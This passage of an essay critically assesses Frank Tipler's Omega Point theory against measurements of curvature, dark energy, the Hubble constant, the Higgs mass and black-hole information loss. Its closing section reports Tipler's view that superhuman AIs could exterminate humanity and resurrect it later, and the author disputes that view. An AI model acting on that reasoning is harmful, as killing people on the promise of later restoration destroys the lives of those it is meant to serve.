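Space could still be closed. The Planck satellite team combined its observations with galaxy surveys and found a total density, including dark energy, of 0.9993 ± 0.0019 times the critical value. The uncertainty is about five times the largest excess that Tipler allowed and nearly 500 times the smallest. Much of his range may never be testable, because the density of the part of the universe we can see could differ from the overall average by about one part in 100,000, which would hide a curvature that small.

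There is a recent hint that the universe is slightly open rather than flat, which would refute Tipler's theory if confirmed. *It's All Ok* (2025) points out that a small negative curvature would reduce a mismatch between the microwave background and the latest galaxy maps, though the evidence is below three standard deviations.

The density of matter is now well measured. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) combines two large collections totaling 2,884 supernovae. Assuming flat space and a cosmological constant, it finds a matter density of 0.310 times the critical value, with an uncertainty of about 0.012, whereas Tipler needed a value slightly above 1.

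The measured Hubble constant is also far higher than Tipler predicted. Recent measurements listed by Marcy range from 69 to about 73, and the Planck team's analysis of the microwave background gives about 67. Cosmologists have not explained this disagreement, but even the lowest value is almost 50 per cent above Tipler's limit of 45 and well above the 55 in his appendix. His predictions of the Hubble constant and the matter density both failed because he assumed that matter alone controls the expansion. The stars are about as old as he thought, and dark energy explains how they can be that old in a universe expanding this fast.

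### Why a closed universe can expand forever

Ćirković and Bostrom, in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, responded to the supernova results by applying them to Tipler's idea that life never dies out. They give the equation for the expansion rate H of a universe with matter, curvature and a cosmological constant. If a is the size of the universe relative to today, Ωm the matter density and ΩΛ the density of the cosmological constant, both as fractions of the critical density, then

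H² = H0² [Ωm/a³ − (Ωm + ΩΛ − 1)/a² + ΩΛ]

The expansion stops only if the bracket falls to zero. In a closed universe, the middle term, which represents curvature, is negative. Without a cosmological constant, the matter term shrinks faster than the curvature term as the universe grows, so the two eventually cancel and collapse begins. A cosmological constant does not shrink. If it is large enough, the matter and curvature terms become negligible before the bracket can reach zero, so the closed universe expands forever.

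Tipler's universe is so nearly flat that almost any cosmological constant would be large enough to prevent its collapse. Expansion never stops if ΩΛ is greater than 4K³/(27Ωm²), where K is Ωm + ΩΛ − 1. With a matter density close to 1 and K equal to 4×10⁻⁴, the top of his range, this threshold is about 10⁻¹¹. The measured value of ΩΛ is about 0.7. Tipler therefore needed the Higgs field and the cosmological constant to cancel almost perfectly, and supernova observations showed that they do not.

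Ćirković and Bostrom concluded that life cannot survive forever in any single universe with a lasting cosmological constant. By their formula, the event horizon is about 17 billion light-years away, and the energy left inside it runs out. They allowed that life might still escape into new universes, as Linde had suggested, but this raises the question of why no older civilisation has already arrived in ours.

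### Could the universe still collapse?

The argument against collapse depends on dark energy lasting, and some evidence suggests that it is weakening. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers use this distance as a ruler to measure how the universe has expanded. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) reports these measurements from the project's first three years of data.

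Researchers describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. They usually let it vary as w = w0 + wa(1 − a), where w0 is the present value and wa describes the change. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) summarises DESI's finding that, with microwave background data included, changing dark energy fits better than a constant by 3.1 standard deviations. Adding supernova data gives a figure between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which supernova collection the analysis uses.

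More recent results have not strengthened the case for changing dark energy. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combines the full Dark Energy Survey with the DESI measurements and finds a preference for it of 2.3 standard deviations without using the microwave background. *Supernovae Unite* combines the microwave background with its larger supernova collection and both surveys' distance measurements. It finds w0 = −0.86 and wa = −0.60, a preference of 2.5 or 3.1 standard deviations depending on the statistical method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises the more flexible model, favours changing dark energy only weakly.

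Cosmologists disagree about what to make of this. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by the DESI result. George Efstathiou of Cambridge notes that the team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. The newest figures are at around three standard deviations or less, so weakening dark energy is a serious possibility but far from established. For now, the expansion is still speeding up (Lea 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*).

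The universe would not collapse just because dark energy weakened. If dark energy faded to nothing in a flat universe, the expansion would slow but never reverse. A collapse requires either closed space or something that pulls inwards once dark energy has faded. In late 1998 Hal Finney, another contributor to the Extropians list, pointed out that a determined defender of Tipler could imagine a cosmological constant that is repulsive now and contractive later. He added that there was no evidence for one.

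Physicists have since published models that work in a similar way. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (Luu, Qiu and Tye, 2025) combines a negative cosmological constant, which pulls inwards, with the energy of a very light particle called an axion. The axion's energy currently outweighs the constant, but as that energy thins out, the constant takes over. The model's best fit gives the universe a total lifespan of 33 billion years. The expansion would stop in 11 billion years and the collapse would end about 20 billion years from now, according to Space Daily's *After two decades in which standard cosmology favoured endless expansion* (2026).

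Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, study a different field and find a 93.8 per cent preference for a future in which empty space has negative energy, which could lead to collapse. That figure assumes their model is correct, so it is not the probability that the universe will collapse. A wide range of other models fit the same data, and in many of them the universe expands forever.

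A collapse on the timetable of Luu and colleagues would come far too soon for Tipler, who needed the expansion to last at least several hundred thousand times longer. Even at today's expansion rate, the universe would only about double in size in 11 billion years. It could then shrink by a factor of less than 100 before reaching 100 kelvin. That much shrinkage would let light circle the universe in one direction but not in all three.

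Life also could not take control of the whole universe. A signal sent today could cover only a few tens of billions of light-years, measured by present distances, before the universe ends. Even at the largest curvature in Tipler's range, the far side of the universe is about 2 trillion light-years away. If space is flat and infinite, as these models allow, it has no far side and cannot end in an Omega Point.

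A much slower collapse could still meet Tipler's requirements for timing and size. Dark energy would have to fade to less than about a trillionth of today's critical density without becoming negative, and space would have to be closed, with a total density today between about one part in a million and one part in ten thousand above critical. The universe could then expand for about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ years before its curvature caused it to start collapsing. Present data are consistent with this scenario but provide no evidence for it.

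## How Tipler revised the theory

Tipler at first rejected the supernova results. In *Tipler & Omega in an accelerating cosmos*, a post to the Extropians list, Broderick (2000) quoted Tipler's reply from the website of *Skeptic* magazine. Tipler agreed that if the results were correct, his theory was false. But he argued that they must be wrong, because he had derived the theory from the best-tested laws of physics. Such a conclusion, he wrote, "outweighs an experimental claim which is inconsistent with other experiments".

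Physicists sometimes dismiss a surprising measurement for this reason. But two rival teams had found the acceleration independently, and the long argument Tipler had built on well-tested laws was not itself well tested. Hal Finney doubted the argument but approved of Tipler's refusal to back down: "That is what you have to do with a falsifiable theory."

By March 2000, Tipler no longer disputed the measurement. In *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, he, Graber and colleagues accepted that the expansion was probably accelerating but argued that the acceleration would end. They ruled out a permanent cosmological constant and proposed quintessence, a field whose energy can change over time. If the field eventually thinned out as fast as ordinary matter, a closed universe's curvature would cause it to collapse.

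In this version, Tipler made the testable claim that dark energy is not a cosmological constant, but he soon dropped it. In April 2001, in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, he argued only that any cosmological constant must eventually be cancelled out. That November, in *Genesis*, he proposed that future life would cancel it. He developed the idea in a 2005 article for *Reports on Progress in Physics*, which he later posted online as *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007).

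### How life would stop the expansion

The mechanism again relies on a near-perfect cancellation between the Higgs field and a positive cosmological constant. Tipler assumed that the two cancel exactly when every field is at its lowest possible energy. He argued that electroweak tunnelling, a quantum process, produced more matter than antimatter in the early universe and left the fields slightly above their lowest energy. In his account, this small excess is the dark energy that now accelerates the expansion, and it stays constant for as long as the matter exists.

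Life would then run the process in reverse, destroying protons and other matter particles to release their energy. Civilisations would have good reason to do this, because fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy, while destroying it would release all of it. As the matter disappeared, the fields would settle to their lowest energy and the dark energy would vanish. A closed universe would then stop expanding and collapse. Left alone, protons would outlast the black holes, so Tipler's theory requires life to destroy them sooner.

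The Standard Model allows electroweak tunnelling, but under it empty space has the same energy before and after. Making matter this way should therefore leave no dark energy behind, and destroying the matter should not remove any. Tipler proposed the connection between tunnelling and dark energy but did not calculate how much energy would be left over.

He also had to explain how life could destroy matter throughout the universe when the acceleration limits how far it can travel. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, put this limit at about 10 billion light-years. He concluded that other civilisations must exist, roughly one in each region of that size, and that all of them will burn their matter in the same way. Yet in the same article he used the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that intelligence has less than a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of evolving on a planet with single-celled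 life. He answered that the laws of physics require the universe to reach the Omega Point and so guarantee whatever evolution is needed to get there, which means the only reason to expect these civilisations is that the theory requires them.

### A second Higgs prediction

In the 2005 article, Tipler also predicted a new Higgs mass, 196 ± 4 GeV. Quantum corrections tend to raise the mass, and he argued that they would raise it to the highest value at which the vacuum is stable. If it went any higher, the masses of the Higgs and of the quarks inside neutrons would grow uncontrollably. Neutrons would turn into tiny black holes and evaporate, which he held to be impossible. He read the limit off the older diagram by Cabibbo and colleagues, using a top quark mass of 178 GeV.

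The measured mass of 125 GeV is 71 GeV below the predicted 196 GeV, almost 18 times the stated error, and lies near the opposite edge of the stable region. This failure damages the revised theory more than the failed 220 GeV prediction does, because Tipler derived 196 GeV from the principle he now uses to prove that the universe must collapse. He had chosen 220 GeV because it would give life the best chance.

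Tipler does not appear to have responded directly to the 125 GeV result. In a November 2024 interview, the science journalist John Horgan asked him how the theory had changed since the book (Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*). Tipler replied that most of his predictions had been wrong because he had expected the acceleration to happen while the universe was contracting. He called this "the worst mistake of my life" and dismissed as nonsense the special coupling between gravity and the Higgs field that his assumption had required. He did not mention the Higgs mass. His mistake might explain why he predicted 220 GeV, a mass meant to provide a strong brake during the collapse, but it cannot explain the 196 GeV prediction, which he made after accepting that the acceleration is happening now.

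### The claimed proof

In the book, Tipler had assumed that life lasts forever and worked out the consequences. He told Horgan that he could now prove the Omega Point theory from the known laws of physics. The proof has three steps:

1. Black holes exist, and Stephen Hawking showed that they slowly evaporate. If one evaporated completely, the information inside it would disappear. This would violate unitarity, the rule of quantum mechanics that forbids the destruction of information about a system's state. The universe must therefore end before any black hole finishes evaporating, and general relativity allows this only if the universe collapses.
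2. If the collapsing universe had event horizons, the Bekenstein bound would force its entropy towards zero. The Second Law of Thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot decrease, so there can be no horizons, and the universe must end in a single point.
3. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable if nothing guides it. Only intelligent life can steer the universe into such a state, so life must survive until the end.

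### Must the universe end before black holes evaporate?

Tipler and his students gave the universe about 10^64 years to collapse, their figure for the lifetime of a black hole as heavy as the Sun (the usual figure is nearer 10^67). This deadline matters only if complete evaporation destroys information. Hawking's calculation uses quantum mechanics for matter but Einstein's classical theory for gravity, so it may leave out effects that let the information escape. Hawking at first concluded that unitarity fails, but in 2004 he accepted that the information gets out. Tipler's argument works only if both the original calculation and unitarity are exactly right.

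Finney made a similar point in 2000. He admitted that he did not know Hawking's result, but thought any such result had to be tentative because nobody had successfully combined relativity with quantum mechanics. At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees objected that many physicists, himself included, did not accept Hawking's proof. Tipler replied that they still had to explain how the information escapes, and that every solution except his required new laws of physics.

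That reply is much weaker now. In 2019 Geoffrey Penington, and independently Ahmed Almheiri, Netta Engelhardt, Donald Marolf and Henry Maxfield, calculated how the entropy of a black hole's radiation changes as the black hole evaporates. Hawking had calculated that this entropy keeps rising, which means that information is being lost. The 2019 calculations showed it rising and then falling, as unitarity requires, without a new force, a new particle or an end to the universe. Most of these calculations use simplified black holes, and physicists still disagree about how the information gets into the radiation. But they give good reason to think that a black hole can evaporate completely without violating unitarity, in which case the proof fails at its first step.

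### Must the horizons disappear?

The Bekenstein bound limits the information I in a region of radius R and energy E:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A region can hold only so much energy before it becomes a black hole, and putting that maximum into the formula gives a limit proportional to R². George Ellis and David Coule argued that this second limit applies to a collapsing universe. As R shrinks to zero, so does the limit, which would make Tipler's unlimited memory impossible.

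Tipler had a good answer, based on the entropy of the radiation already in the universe, which cannot fall as the universe shrinks. He calculated that this entropy would exceed Ellis and Coule's limit when the temperature reached about 50,000 GeV, or about 1,000 GeV if the universe is much larger than the part we can see. Both temperatures are far below the energies at which quantum gravity matters, so he concluded that their limit cannot apply to a universe without horizons. Without horizons, the energy of the collapse can grow fast enough for the first version of the bound to allow unlimited information.

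But the same calculation casts doubt on his proof that horizons must disappear. He got a contradiction by applying the limit to the whole universe, but in his 2005 article he says that R should be the radius of the horizon if there is one. In the simplest collapse of a universe filled with radiation, the entropy inside an observer's horizon falls as t^(3/2) and the limit falls as t², where t is the time remaining. The entropy stays below the limit until roughly 10⁻⁴³ seconds before the end, when no accepted theory applies. The Second Law isn't violated either, because the missing entropy still exists outside the observer's horizon.

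Raphael Bousso removed the difficulty more generally in 1999. His version of the bound limits the entropy that can cross a set of converging light rays, rather than the entropy in a whole volume of space, so it does not force the entropy of a collapsing universe to zero. Jacob Bekenstein, who had devised the original bound, accepted the change. Tipler rejected it and warned against reformulating a law to get the conclusions one expects. The warning is reasonable, but physicists have since proved versions of Bousso's bound under broad conditions.

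### Must life steer the collapse?

Here Tipler returned to his book's idea of steering a chaotic collapse with small nudges, citing John Barrow on the chaos and James Yorke and colleagues on the steering. He also cited Malcolm MacCallum's finding that closed universes ending in a single point are a vanishingly small fraction of the possibilities. He added that removing the horizons would take infinitely many nudges, so life would have to process an infinite amount of information.

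Yorke's work shows that deliberate steering can succeed, but not that it is necessary. If the laws of physics really forbid horizons, they rule out every collapse that doesn't end in a single point, so the universe would have to end that way even without life to steer it, however rare such endings are among the possible collapses.

Tipler and colleagues also described a universe that loses its horizons without the action of life. Near the end, a quintessence field makes the universe's size shrink in direct proportion to the time remaining. Light can then circle the universe infinitely many times, because the distance it can travel, relative to the universe's size, grows without limit. They doubted that the real universe could end this way, because by then the energy of its unevenness would overwhelm the field. But the example shows that a universe without horizons need not contain life.

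### What could still prove the theory wrong?

In his *Skeptic* reply, Tipler had accepted that the supernova findings would refute his theory if they were correct. Once he claimed to have proved that the universe must collapse, the present acceleration could no longer refute the theory, because he could always say that the acceleration would eventually end. In 2007 he still conceded that endless acceleration would make the theory false, but nobody can observe that the acceleration is endless. Critics therefore have to attack the premises of the proof or the other predictions he attached to it.

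Some of those predictions are testable. In *Genesis* he wrote that the Large Hadron Collider would produce no tiny black holes, and that finding even one would refute his theory. Some physicists had suggested that the collider might make one every second. It has found none, although most physicists expected none either. In a 2005 article he wrote that the up quark, one of the particles inside protons and neutrons, probably has no mass. Computer calculations of the strong nuclear force have since put its mass at about 2 MeV, clearly above zero. In his account of dark energy, it stays constant until life begins destroying matter on a vast scale. That account is wrong if further measurements confirm the hints that dark energy is already weakening.

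Unlike Tipler, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, took the universe's accelerating expansion as evidence against the theory. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he had rejected Tipler's theology but defended the physics. He argued that nature must allow a universal computer capable of simulating any physical environment, and that an Omega Point would provide the unlimited computing this requires. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he called the theory refuted.

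### The background radiation test

Tipler also proposes a new test involving the cosmic background radiation. In the Standard Model, electromagnetism is a mixture of two more basic fields, called SU(2)_L and U(1) after their mathematical symmetries. The SU(2)_L field acts only on left-handed particles, which at high speeds are those whose spin points opposite to their direction of motion. Tipler argues that the universe began with only this field and that the background radiation may be its remnant. If so, the radiation is not ordinary light and should interact with only half the electrons it meets.

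It should therefore pass more easily through a thin layer of a material that conducts electricity. For a graphite film 29 nanometres thick, Tipler calculated the following:

| Frequency | Ordinary radiation transmitted | SU(2)_L radiation transmitted | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GHz | 22.8% | 31.8% | 39% |
| 10 GHz | 71.8% | 78.5% | 9% |

The experiment would compare the background radiation with an ordinary source at the same temperature. Tipler thought it would cost a few thousand dollars and take a day. He said an excess would confirm his idea, but warned that finding none might not rule it out, because reflections inside the filter could turn the radiation into ordinary light.

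The idea conflicts with the Standard Model on which he bases it. At low energies, a pure SU(2)_L field combines ordinary light with the field of the Z boson. The Z boson is far too heavy to exist as radiation only 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so only the ordinary light could reach us, and it interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed electrons.

The evidence Tipler cited has also weakened. Very energetic cosmic rays should lose energy by colliding with the background radiation, yet the Japanese detector AGASA had seen more of them than this allows. Tipler took the excess as a sign that the background radiation was not ordinary light. In 2008 two larger experiments, HiRes and the Pierre Auger Observatory, reported that the number of cosmic rays drops sharply at about the expected energy. Tipler still cited cosmic rays as evidence in 2024.

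Tipler told Horgan that the technology investor Peter Thiel had paid for an apparatus to look for the SU(2)_L field. He said he had seen the same signal every time he observed the background radiation, and that the result was "looking good for the Omega Point Theory". Horgan's article includes a photograph and graphs, but Tipler gives no measured excess or margin of error in his answers and does not say how he excluded microwaves from the ground, the atmosphere or the instrument. The list of papers on his website, *Technical Articles*, includes none on the result. His description is too incomplete to count as evidence until other researchers can examine the data and repeat the measurement.

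A confirmed signal would support Tipler's account of how the universe began, but not his claims that it will collapse or that life will guide it. Finney, who read the 2005 article when it came out, thought the radiation idea was interesting and might be worth investigating, but he noted that it had little connection to the rest of the theory.

### Why Tipler does not fear AI

Horgan also asked whether AI might destroy us. Tipler replied that superhuman AIs could exterminate humanity if they wished, but that he was not worried because they would know they could resurrect us later. They would think of killing us as "putting us on ice", and he thought they would be morally obliged to bring us back. But an AI could know that it had this obligation and still ignore it. The resurrection also depends on the unlimited computing power of a collapsing universe, so the AIs could not carry it out if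 the universe expands forever.
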